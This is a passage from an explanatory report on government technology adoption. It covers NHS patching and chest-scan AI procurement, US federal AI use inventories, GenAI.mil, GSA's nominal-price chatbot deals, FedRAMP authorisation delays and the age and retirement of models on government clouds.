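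Machines running Windows XP were a smaller but more difficult problem. Some MRI scanners had XP built in, and only the manufacturer could update it. NHS England and NHS Digital said these manufacturers' support was often poor. A trust could disconnect the scanner from the network, but staff would then have to move the images some other way. Replacing an expensive scanner that still takes good pictures just to get a newer operating system would be hard to justify. It is better for hospitals to deal with this when they buy a scanner, by requiring the manufacturer to supply updates for as long as they are likely to use it.

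WannaCry hit organisations in many countries, but the auditors looked only at the NHS in England, so their findings don't prove that public hospitals were worse than businesses at installing patches. The Windows 7 failures do show that organisations can leave a free patch uninstalled for two months even when they have been told twice to install it.

### AI for chest scans

The best evidence on how a health service adopts AI comes from an English programme for reading chest X-rays and CT scans. Its tools are image-recognition systems that mark possible signs of disease or move urgent scans up the queue. NHS England launched the programme in July 2023 with £21 million for 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, grouped into 12 regional networks that would each choose a tool for all of their trusts.

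*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) covers the work from March to September 2024. The researchers studied ten of the networks, three of them in depth. They interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. Of the two networks that didn't take part, one had joined late and the other was having serious trouble with the project, so the interviews may understate the difficulties.

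NHS England had planned for contracts by November 2023 and the first clinical use in December. This is what happened in the three networks studied in depth:

| Network | Contract signed | Tools in clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| A | March 2024 | September–December 2024 |
| B | May 2024 | July–December 2024 |
| C | September 2024 | January 2025 |

Of the programme's 66 trusts, 24 were using the tools by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. That left 23, just over a third, without them a year and a half after the planned start.

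The buyers had dedicated money, and every supplier had already qualified for a national framework agreement. At the Pentagon, orders under that sort of arrangement are signed in a median of 21 days, but here it took much longer. Each network received between four and nine bids and had to assemble a panel that understood radiology, hospital IT, procurement and AI. Some panel members were not confident they could tell the bids apart. The bids included a lot of technical paperwork but little sign that suppliers had adapted them to local systems. Panel members thought a demonstration on their own systems would have helped.

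Choosing a winner caused more delay. All the networks received queries from losing suppliers, from requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. Some appointed a lead trust whose contract the others would adopt, while in other networks every trust arranged its own contract. Sixteen companies bid, but the ten networks chose only two suppliers between them.

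After signing, the hospitals had to connect the tools to their imaging systems, which often differed between trusts, so staff in many networks had to repeat the work in each trust. Every trust also had its own safety and data protection forms, and many were unable or unwilling to accept anyone else's. Some approval committees met rarely. Radiologists were busy, especially in winter, and some senior clinicians worried about who would be responsible if the AI missed a disease, which the training did not settle. The projects went better where a network had already standardised its IT or had a full-time project manager.

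It is less clear what patients lost because of the delay. A separate trial, LungIMPACT, tested whether moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue speeds up cancer diagnosis. It covered 93,326 X-rays at five NHS trusts, according to UHB's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. Radiologists reported on scans sooner, but UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, said that the time to a cancer diagnosis did not fall significantly. The trial changed only the order of the queue. Some tools in the NHS programme do other things, and an agency can't know in advance which delays will be harmless.

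### Would a private buyer have been faster?

The chest scan programme allows a rough estimate of how much of the delay came from buying. In the three networks, the contracts were four, six and ten months late, and the first trust in each network began using the tools nine, seven and 13 months late. Contracting accounts for about 20 of those 29 months, or roughly two-thirds. Measured to the last trust in each network, the share is a little over half. The estimate covers only three networks, and some of the contracting delay had other causes, such as panel members who were short of time or didn't know much about AI.

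A private hospital group would probably have avoided part of that. It could have picked a supplier without a public tender, would have faced fewer legal challenges from losing bidders and, with one head office, would not have needed dozens of independent bodies to agree to a contract. But it would still have needed medical device approval, safety checks, connections to its imaging systems and radiologists willing to use the tool. Ramsay and colleagues note that the obstacles they found resemble those in research on other healthcare innovations, digital or not. A private company could just as easily have made NHS England's mistake of allowing about a month between contract and first use, when it actually took two to six months.

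Private organisations also had to move to IPv6, but without federal purchasing rules, and in 2012 they were further behind than government. Government had a deadline, while companies whose old addresses still worked had little reason to hurry. The deadlines had much less effect once agencies had the harder task of switching the old system off instead of just adding the new one. Other countries moved faster. HSToday gives IPv6 rates above 75% for India, France and Germany in October 2025, compared with about 50% for the United States. These national figures include home users and companies, so the American shortfall was not only the government's.

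The evidence doesn't support a standard number of years by which government trails business. It suggests that reforms to speed up tenders, like the American ones now under way, will remove only part of the delay, and very little of it for technology that agencies already own. Adoption was easiest in these cases when a supplier turned something on for its existing customers, as Cloudflare did with IPv6. A software company can similarly add an AI assistant to an agency's existing office subscription, without the delay of a tender and the review that comes with it.

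## How quickly did generative AI reach government staff?

Some American officials were using AI at work within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the government took almost three years to offer it to everybody. In the second quarter of 2023, 10% of public-sector employees told Gallup that they used AI at least a few times a week, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. The first cheap deals covering every federal agency came in August 2025, and the Pentagon opened a chatbot platform to its whole workforce that December.

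### What agencies report

The longest-running official record is the inventory of AI uses that US federal agencies have had to compile since a 2020 executive order. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by a researcher at the Washington think tank Brookings, compares the inventories from 2023 to 2025 and draws on interviews with technologists at eight agencies. Agencies listed 710 uses in 2023, about 2,100 in 2024 and more than 3,600 in 2025. Over the same two years, the number of agencies reporting any use rose from 21 to 41.

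Five large agencies have accounted for more than half of these uses every year. The combined share of all large agencies, those with more than 15,000 employees, rose from 69% in 2024 to 76% in 2025. The average large agency listed 211 uses in 2025, compared with 48 for the average midsize agency and five for the average small one.

Small agencies that reported any AI uses are not necessarily behind, though. An agency with five uses and fewer than 1,000 staff has at least one use for every 200 employees. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists about 370 uses for more than 400,000 employees, or less than one per thousand.

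The inventories are a weak measure of how many people use AI. One entry can represent a chatbot for a whole department or a tool for a single office. Some agencies listed the statistical programming languages R and Stata as uses of AI, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. Part of the growth probably comes from OMB clarifying what agencies should report. The inventories also leave out national security and research uses, the Pentagon, some intelligence agencies and the AI work of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Trump set up in 2025.

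Many of the listed uses were also not yet in service. Where agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% of the uses were pilots or at an earlier stage. Brookings warns that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale. Agencies also seem to need outside help to get AI into full operation. Contractors worked on 72% of the uses in full operation, but on only about half of those that agencies had yet to deploy.

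### Officials and private-sector workers

Surveys are a better measure of how many people use AI. In the last quarter of 2025, 43% of public-sector employees told Gallup that they used it at work at least a few times a year, up from 17% in mid-2023. The share using it at least a few times a week had doubled to 21%. Gallup concluded that federal and state workers were closing a gap that many had assumed was wide.

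Gallup put total AI use in government and public policy at about 41–43% in 2025, roughly level with healthcare and manufacturing but below professional services (62%), finance (64%) and technology (77%). Professional services and finance are the fairer comparison, because a caseworker's job is more like a job at an insurance company than one in a factory. Government was about 20 percentage points behind those two sectors.

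Officials who use AI also use it less often. About half of public-sector users were frequent users, compared with 58% in professional services and 74% in technology. Government therefore seems to have both problems seen with earlier technologies, late adoption and light use. Cheap access should help with late adoption, but it may not do much to increase how often officials use AI.

The gap may have changed since then. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reported Gallup's figures for all American workers in the second quarter of 2026, when 52% used AI at work, 30% used it frequently and 15% used it daily. Gallup collected these figures half a year after the public-sector survey, so comparing the two directly would exaggerate the gap.

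Some of this use was probably unofficial. Gallup counts anyone who says they used AI at work at least a few times a year, which would include an official who pastes a letter into a personal AI account. Only 37% of public-sector employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, so at least 6% were using AI without knowing of one. They weren't necessarily breaking a rule, and the share using unapproved tools could be much higher or lower.

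### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon gave its staff an official tool all at once. On 9 December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, which gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone to start immediately, writing that "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day." The launch caused confusion. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" made at least one Army office suspect hackers.

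Before GenAI.mil launched, only about 80,000 people in the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, were using generative AI, mostly through models the military had built. GenAI.mil passed a million users within two months, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Executive Gov reported 1.7 million users in July.

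The department's figures conflict on how often people use GenAI.mil. In June its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gave a count from three weeks earlier of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, or requests to the model. That is about 44 prompts per user over five and a half months, or two a week. If 1.5 million people had each sent even one prompt a day, they would have reached 57 million in under six weeks.

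James Mazol, a senior research official, gave a more believable account in September. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes him as saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and about half a million used it "pretty much every day". That is about one in six, similar to the 15% of all American workers who told Gallup they used AI daily. The two figures come from very different methods, but they are not evidence that Hegseth's order made the military unusually keen to use AI.

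The total number of users is uncertain. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that figure from a top Pentagon official in the same week that Mazol spoke. The number of people who used the platform in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used it. Officials had been quoting 1.7 million since July, so Mazol's total may have been out of date.

The Pentagon has also started to replace other software with the platform. Offices that relied on GAMECHANGER, its specialised search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, now rely on a commercial model. The Pentagon's AI office announced that it would close GAMECHANGER on 26 June, the day users got a trial version of the same search on GenAI.mil, with the full version expected later in the summer (CDAO, 2026).

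### A chatbot for a dollar

Most civilian agencies got their cheap access through OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates software prices for the whole government. Agencies then order through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalogue of contracts with the main terms already set. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. The catalogue price had been $191 per user, according to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, an agency with 5,000 employees would have paid $955,000 to cover them all.

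The deal removed two delays. GSA had done the negotiating, so an agency could place an order, which is usually much quicker than holding a tender. Agencies also did not have to ask Congress for the money first, because the price was a dollar. An agency still had to authorise the system's security and train its staff, and if it wanted more than a chat window, it had to connect the tool to its own records.

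Other vendors made similar offers. xAI's price was the lowest, at $0.42 per agency. The offers from the other three came up for renewal in autumn 2026:

| Product | Opening offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage, from October 2026 to December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | Extended to 31 October 2026, then 40% off usage |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency for a year | Extended to 15 November 2026, then to 28 February 2027 |

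GSA promises no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment under the new OpenAI agreement. Agencies pay half the usual price for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* adds that the company is waiving its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and extending the offer to state, local and tribal governments. Anthropic's new deal for Claude works in much the same way, according to Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026) reported in November that Google was keeping its nominal price for now. GSA's own AI platform, USAi, used to be free but now charges agencies too. In return, GSA will handle the buying and testing, according to Bracken's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026).

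Paying by use is fair to an agency that rarely uses its chatbot, but it makes the bill harder to predict. Wilkinson cites the research firm Gartner, which blames vendors for being unclear about how they count and charge for tokens. Wilkinson also cites an analyst at Forrester, a rival firm, who warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. Training caseworkers to use the assistant well therefore adds to the bill.

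Federal budgeting makes this worse because, according to Brookings, the process starts a year and a half before the fiscal year. OpenAI's new prices took effect on 1 October 2026, the first day of fiscal 2027. On Brookings's timeline, agencies began planning that year's budget around April 2025, four months before the $1 offer existed. An agency that gave ChatGPT to everyone between then and the price change is now paying for it from a budget that officials began drafting before they had it.

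### Did the prices speed things up?

GSA says that OneGov's AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee, more than twice the old annual price of ChatGPT. The figure is better read as the size of the discount than as money saved, because most agencies surely wouldn't have bought all those licences at the higher price.

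The timing suggests that the prices explain only part of the growth. The inventories grew by about 1,400 entries in 2024, before any of these deals, and by about 1,500 in 2025. Use among public-sector employees was already rising in 2023, and Gallup's respondents included state workers, whom the 2025 offers did not cover. Private-sector use was growing at the same time without help from GSA. Michael explained the Pentagon's growth by saying that staff were already using chatbots in their private lives and "It just wasn't available at work," which would mean that permission mattered more than price.

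The deals probably did more for agencies with no spare money or buying team. Brookings found that centralised buying and shared tools had eased some of the difficulty, particularly for smaller agencies. The deals also made it cheap to give staff several products at once. At the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs human resources for the federal government, more than 70% of employees use at least one language model (Jamison, 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*). They can choose from ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude. But OPM isn't typical, because it is a small office-based agency whose technology chief is enthusiastic about AI.

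The evidence of dependence is stronger. GSA's Laura Stanton said the original deals were meant to let agencies try new technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. A year later GSA spoke of ensuring "continued access to critical AI tools". No agency seems to have treated the end of the trial as a natural point to stop, and three vendors had to extend or replace their offers to avoid a gap in access. Wilkinson says agencies are contending with "dependency on promotional pricing."

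OPM's technology chief, Adam Starr, wants to keep several tools so that staff can move to the best one and vendors have to compete. An agency that does this depends less on any single company, and the new contracts let it stop paying at any time. But it would still find it hard to do without chatbots altogether, since staff will have reorganised their work around them. I think the nominal prices shortened the wait for some agencies by months and left nearly all of them with a running cost that nobody had budgeted for, probably in that order of importance.

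### Chatbots and decisions

An official with a chatbot decides when to use it and can ignore its answers. If a benefits agency instead builds a model into its claims system, every claim goes through the model, and replacing it means testing the whole process again. The Pentagon's AI strategy separates these two uses of AI. MeriTalk lists GenAI.mil, which is for all staff, as one project and AI agents for internal workflows as another, alongside several for combat and intelligence.

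By number of users, the growth has been overwhelmingly in chatbots. Michael's examples of how people use GenAI.mil were writing job descriptions and drafting an annual report to Congress, which supposedly took five hours instead of 200. Harper separately reported that more than 100,000 people use Maven, the military's AI system for intelligence and targeting. That is about 6% of the number who have used GenAI.mil.

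The civilian inventories give a rough measure of the other kind. In 2024 agencies had to flag uses that could affect people's rights or safety, meaning those that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and they flagged 351. In 2025 the Trump administration changed the test to "high-impact" uses, where AI is "the principal basis" for an outcome, and agencies flagged 445. The increase of 94 was about 6% of that year's growth in all uses.

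The new definition is narrower, which hides some of the increase. Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those flagged in 2024, 175 still had the label in 2025 and 32 had lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. If agencies downgraded the unmatched uses at the same rate, the real share of growth would be about a tenth.

Even that may be too low, because officials apply the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated a use as not high-impact if the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labelled its uses high-impact while noting that staff did not rely on the output alone. Under the first reading, the benefits agency's summarising assistant would probably not be labelled high-impact, though a caseworker who reads only the summary will base the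 decision on whatever the model included.

The number of uses is also a poor measure of how many people they affect. The Social Security Administration lists only about 33 uses of AI, but 17 of them support service delivery and benefits processing. The Federal Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to assess the "potential for misconduct" of new inmates and assign them security levels, according to Fortune (2026). One such system could matter more than hundreds of drafting tools. Brookings points to the Netherlands and Australia, where failures of automated systems older than the current chatbots caused serious financial and psychological harm, and the Dutch failure helped bring down the government.

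A chatbot can also end up making decisions even if nobody has built it into a larger system. Fortune, citing court documents, reports that DOGE used ChatGPT to flag federally funded diversity initiatives and cancelled a museum's $350,000 grant for replacing its heating and ventilation system. The inventories don't cover DOGE's work, so this use would not appear in them.

Agencies know less than they should about even the AI systems they report. OMB requires them to describe the testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals for each high-impact use. In 2025, more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked at least some of that information.

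## How old are the models available on government networks?

An American official who opens an AI assistant in December 2026 may be using a model released a few months earlier or one from spring 2025. A model's age, counted from its public release, depends on how long it took to reach the agency and how long the agency keeps it. Security approval causes much of the delay before a model arrives, and that delay varies a lot with the sensitivity of the data.

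### Approving a cloud service

Most of these models run on cloud services, which the US government vets through the General Services Administration's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). A provider documents its security, an independent assessor tests it, and agencies can then reuse the results. FedRAMP has traditionally graded services as Low, Moderate or High, depending on how much damage a breach could do. The Pentagon has its own scale, on which Impact Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified data. Classified networks have separate rules.

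Each agency still has to decide for itself whether to accept a service's risk, but according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people thought a FedRAMP authorisation meant that the whole government had accepted it. FedRAMP therefore now issues "certifications" in classes A to D. Class B roughly corresponds to Low, C to Moderate and D to High, while A is a new entry level. A certification covers only the security of the service, so the benefits agency would still have to check whether the model summarises case files accurately.

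FedRAMP had a long review queue for years. By mid-2024 it had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years, and more than 75 others that agencies had already approved were waiting for its review. A year later, fewer than 15 were waiting and a review typically took less than five weeks, according to FedRAMP (2025). The review is only the last stage, after a company has prepared its evidence and, on the traditional route, found an agency to sponsor it.

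In March 2025 GSA announced a faster route to FedRAMP authorisation, called 20x. Companies on the old route describe their security at length, often in Word and Excel templates. Under 20x they submit measurable evidence, organised around "Key Security Indicators", much of which software can check. Four companies received the first pilot authorisations, at the Low level, in July 2025. FedRAMP had authorised more than 100 services in the previous six months, so the old route must have handled nearly all of them.

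In August 2025, FedRAMP began giving AI chatbots priority for authorization. To qualify, a company had to offer a chatbot for everyday use by federal workers and sell it through GSA's catalogue (FedRAMP 2025). It also had to show demand from at least five large agencies or get a recommendation from the government's chief information officers, and it had to be ready for FedRAMP's 20x authorization process within two months. GSA said 20x would shorten authorization from months to a few weeks.

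ChatGPT Enterprise joined the priority list on 2 September 2025, and OpenAI planned to get a Low authorisation by early November. A government shutdown then intervened, and FedRAMP revised its plans for the next pilot (FedRAMP, *The Work Continues*, 2025). OpenAI (2026) announced a Moderate authorisation on 27 April 2026, nearly eight months after the product joined the list. The higher level explains some of the extra time, but the estimate of "a few weeks" was optimistic.

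FedRAMP opened 20x to all cloud providers in summer 2026. Will reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, had earned the first full Class C certification around the start of November (*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, 2026). Gemini for Government has a Class B pilot certification, ChatGPT has a Class C pilot certification, and Anthropic has begun the process. FedRAMP says that agencies already use the pilot-certified products widely, but admits that it lacks the data to show this.

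The new route does not yet cover the most sensitive unclassified data. FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027. Until then, an agency with High data needs a service that went through the old route, such as the separate government clouds run by Microsoft and Amazon.

Critics worry more about rigour than speed. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, pointed out that cloud companies pay their supposedly independent assessors, and that FedRAMP's small office was an early target of DOGE. Automated evidence might reduce the conflict of interest a little, because it leaves assessors less to interpret. But a small office that wants to certify thousands of services will have less time to examine each one closely.

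### From release to authorisation

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and an authorised version became available inside Azure Government 17 months later, on 12 August 2024. Agencies in Azure Government could use the model sooner by connecting to Azure's ordinary commercial cloud, where a High authorisation covered it by 1 August 2023, according to Microsoft (2023). Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service within the FedRAMP High* (2024) announced the later approval, which also covered GPT-4o, then three months old.

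The table gives the lag for these and four later OpenAI models. The GPT-5.6 release date is the day Microsoft made the model generally available in its commercial cloud.

| Model | Release | Where agencies could use it | Security level | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Azure commercial cloud | High | 1 August 2023 | 4½ months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Azure Government | High | 12 August 2024 | 17 months |
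| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Azure Government | High | 12 August 2024 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Azure's classified clouds | Secret and Top Secret | 15 January 2026 | About 5 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | AWS GovCloud | High | 25 June 2026 | Nearly 4 months |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise | Moderate | 27 April 2026 | Less than a month |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise | Moderate | By 4 August 2026 | Less than 4 weeks |

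Vendors often announce that a model is "available" before anyone has authorised it. GPT-5.4 became available on 3 June in GovCloud, the separate government cloud run by Amazon's cloud business, AWS (AWS, 2026). Approval at High and at Impact Levels 4 and 5 came three weeks later, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). In between, an agency could have tried out the model, but not with data that needed a High authorisation. Microsoft similarly opened its first OpenAI service in Azure Government to agencies while it was still applying for High.

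At the Moderate level, the lag has fallen below a month. OpenAI already had GPT-5.5 in its authorised environment when it announced the approval. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that GPT-5.6 was live there on 4 August. Once FedRAMP has approved a service, the company can add features by notifying FedRAMP of a "significant change", which is much less work than applying again.

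The lag has fallen on classified networks too. Microsoft's OpenAI service was authorised for the Secret cloud in April 2025, about eight months after its High authorisation (Microsoft, 2025). GPT-5.2 reached both classified clouds about five weeks after its release, and Microsoft (2026) said customers had helped to speed this up.

Authorisation times at the High level show no clear improvement since 2024. GPT-5.4 took longer to be authorised than GPT-4o had two years earlier, though in a different company's cloud. Later models may be arriving faster. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, reached GovCloud on 24 August, 46 days after their commercial release, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). That is an availability date, so it isn't directly comparable with the authorisation dates. Anthropic's models follow a similar pattern.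 Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025 and was available in GovCloud in November, according to AWS (2025).

The agency also has work to do after a model arrives. To switch on Claude Opus 4.8 in GovCloud, an administrator must first accept the licence in a linked commercial account, because this can't be done in GovCloud itself. A second administrator then enables the model in the government account, and staff have to set permissions for the software that will use it, as AWS (2026) explained in a newsletter for GovCloud customers. This may take only an afternoon, but an agency that has no commercial account, or can't get its lawyers to approve the licence, could wait much longer.

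### One cloud, two catalogues

Comparing Microsoft's commercial and government clouds on the same date removes the differences between vendors. In June 2026, the list that Microsoft kept for Azure Government had eight OpenAI models. Three of them convert text into numbers for use in searches. The other five could power the benefits agency's assistant:

| Model | Release | Age in mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
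| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 7 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 months |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 14 months |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 16 months |
| GPT-4o (second version) | November 2024 | 19 months |

Their average age was 14 months. The newest models in Microsoft's commercial cloud were the GPT-5.5 series, released about two months earlier. Commercial customers also still had many old models, including the first version of GPT-4o, which Microsoft had already removed from Azure Government. The government's disadvantage was therefore in access to the newest models. Microsoft didn't offer GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 in Azure Government, although GPT-5.2 had been in the Secret and Top Secret clouds since January.

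One reason is capacity. Microsoft can process a commercial customer's request in any region where it has deployed the model, but Azure Government requests have to run in Arizona or Virginia. Microsoft says that its government clouds typically support one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new version arrives. Supporting fewer versions leaves Microsoft with less to secure and less hardware to reserve, but it gives agencies less time to compare the old version with the new one.

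Vendors cause some of the delay. An agency that buys OpenAI's models through Microsoft has to wait for both companies. Tomlinson (2026), a customer, complained in a March post on Microsoft's support forum, *Azure OpenAI GPT-5.4 Availability*, that even commercial Azure had no meaningful support for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, though this is only one customer's view.

Microsoft added all three GPT-5.6 models to Azure Government on 9 September, according to its *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026). This cut the age of the newest model available there to two months. The commercial cloud had begun to offer GPT-6 Astra six days earlier, at first only to customers in a limited access programme, according to Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra*.

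Amazon's government cloud, GovCloud, has also had recent models. In the second half of October it added xAI's Grok 4.7 and Daybreak Red, an OpenAI model for eligible customers only, but no GPT-6 models, according to an AWS newsletter (2026). Government customers occasionally get access first. In June, GovCloud was the first part of Amazon's cloud to offer GPT-5.4 in Kiro, the company's coding tool, according to another AWS newsletter (2026).

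### The Pentagon's 30-day criterion

The Pentagon has set itself a much stricter standard. In an AI strategy memo dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) wrote that it "cannot be working off models that are months or years old." Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to work with vendors so that the latest models are in use within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

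The same memo sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law, and lists security authorisation and testing among the possible barriers. Hegseth argued that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

No official report seems to show whether the Pentagon has met the target, but the available dates suggest it mostly hasn't. GPT-5.4 got its Impact Level 4 and 5 approval 112 days after release. GPT-5.6 took 46 days to reach Amazon's government cloud and 62 to reach Microsoft's, and those dates mark when it became available there, not when soldiers could use it. GPT-5.2 came closest, at about 35 days on the classified clouds, but Microsoft announced it six days after the memo, too soon for the memo to have had much effect. The only clearly dated release in the table that reached users in time was GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT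 Enterprise, at the civilian Moderate level.

In mid-June, five months after the memo, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* that ChatGPT was still not on GenAI.mil but was due there in early July. Adding a new vendor is harder than updating a model from an existing one, so ChatGPT's absence in June is weak evidence of how quickly the Pentagon will get OpenAI's next model. Release and update dates for Gemini, the first model on the platform, would be better evidence.

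The criterion is also hard to apply. GPT-6 Astra began with limited access, so its "public release" could mean either the first day of that access or the day anyone could buy it. The Pentagon's 30-day limit leaves little time for testing. An agency that used the full 30-day comparison period in GSA's AI clause would miss the deadline unless it got the new model on the day of release.

### Average age

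A model's age on arrival is only part of its average age in use. Suppose each model reaches an agency *d* months after its release, and the agency replaces it every *T* months with another that is also *d* months old. Over that period the model's age rises steadily from *d* to *d* + *T*, so the average is the midpoint:

average model age = *d* + *T*/2

Three hypothetical agencies show how much the age of available models can vary. The first uses a chatbot that the vendor updates every six months. The second waits three months for a model to become available in a government cloud, then keeps it for 18 months. The third installs a local copy of an old model and keeps it for the length of a three-year contract.

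The table converts age into capability using a trend from the research group Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or a little under 1.2 points a month.

| Agency | *d* | *T* | Average age | Age just before replacement | Average gap to the frontier |
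|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated chatbot | 1 month | 6 months | 4 months | 7 months | About 5 points |
| Government cloud | 3 months | 18 months | 12 months | 21 months | 14 points |
| Local copy | 17 months | 36 months | 35 months | 53 months | About 41 points |

FedRAMP's reforms can only reduce *d*, the delay before an agency gets a model. If the second agency got its models after one month instead of three, their average age would fall from 12 months to 10. If it kept the three-month delay but replaced its models every nine months, the average would fall to seven and a half months. But it would then have to revalidate its assistant twice as often, and agencies have shown little interest in testing even once.

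An agency can still end up with a *d* of 17 months by choosing an older model from the catalogue. In June 2026 Microsoft suggested GPT-4.1 as the replacement for the GPT-4o version in Azure Government, which was due to retire on 1 October. By that date GPT-4.1 would be more than 17 months old. GPT-5.1, which was on the same list, was seven months newer.

The conversion to index points is rough. It assumes that each model was the best in the world when it came out, which was never true of smaller models like GPT-4.1 mini, so it understates the gap for an agency that uses one. It also assumes steady progress, while the best score rises in jumps when a company releases a new model. The third agency's figure is the least reliable, because a model that is 35 months old in December 2026 dates from January 2024, before the trend begins.

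Index points also don't measure how useful a model is for a particular task. A model that is 14 points behind may summarise a disability claim as well as the newest one, if the task is easy enough for both, but it could be much worse at finding a flaw in the agency's software before an attacker does. The benefits agency would have to run both models on its own files to find out how much the gap matters.

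## What happens when a model that an agency depends on is withdrawn?

An agency can't keep using an old hosted model indefinitely, even if it is happy with it. When the vendor retires the model, the systems built on it either switch to another model or stop working, and the agency may have had only about a month to test the replacement. A withdrawal can also come without a timetable. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the State Department soon switched its chatbot to an older model.

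### Microsoft's timetable

Microsoft sets a model's retirement schedule from its launch in the commercial cloud, even for customers of Azure Government. It closes the model to new customers after 12 months and normally retires it after 18, so a model that reaches the government cloud three months late is available there for three months less. Microsoft defines existing customers by subscription, the account that pays for a particular set of services. If the benefits agency opened a new subscription for a regional office in month 13, that office couldn't use the model that headquarters was already using.

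Customers can test the replacement in the commercial cloud about 90 days before the old model retires, and in Azure Government about 30 days before. If the replacement reaches Azure Government late, Microsoft postpones the retirement so that customers there still have 30 days. Microsoft warns customers at least 60 days before the retirement and again at least 30 days before, so an agency may get the first warning a month before it can try the replacement in its own cloud. The warnings go to the subscription's owner, who may be a contractor or an IT manager who doesn't know which caseworkers rely on the model.

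On the retirement date, Microsoft automatically moves deployments on shared capacity to the replacement model, but only where the replacement is available in the same region and under the same deployment type. Customers with reserved capacity must switch models themselves. If they don't, every request returns the error "410 Gone".

The benefits agency might be better off with an error than with an automatic upgrade. Caseworkers would notice the error at once and go back to reading whole files, which is slow but familiar. After an upgrade, the summaries would keep coming, but from a model the agency might not have tested, and some caseworkers might never learn that anything had changed.

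The replacement isn't always new, either. When GPT-4.1 replaced the first version of GPT-4o in March 2026, the age of the model in use fell from almost 23 months to just under 12. But by June, Microsoft was planning to keep GPT-4.1 in Azure Government until October 2027. If an agency accepted the upgrade and used GPT-4.1 until then, the model's average age over that period would be about 21 months.

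### Retirement dates in practice

Microsoft's policy is to match the government retirement date to the commercial one, but its June 2026 schedules set some government dates earlier and others later. The table compares these schedules with Anthropic's retirement date for one of its own models, as reported by Zava.

| Model | Release | Where it runs | Retirement date | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
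| GPT-4o (first version) | May 2024 | Azure Government | 31 March 2026 | Almost 23 months |
| GPT-4o (first version) | May 2024 | Azure commercial cloud | 1 October 2026 | Almost 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Azure Government | 14 October 2027 | 30 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Azure commercial cloud | 14 October 2026 | 18 months |
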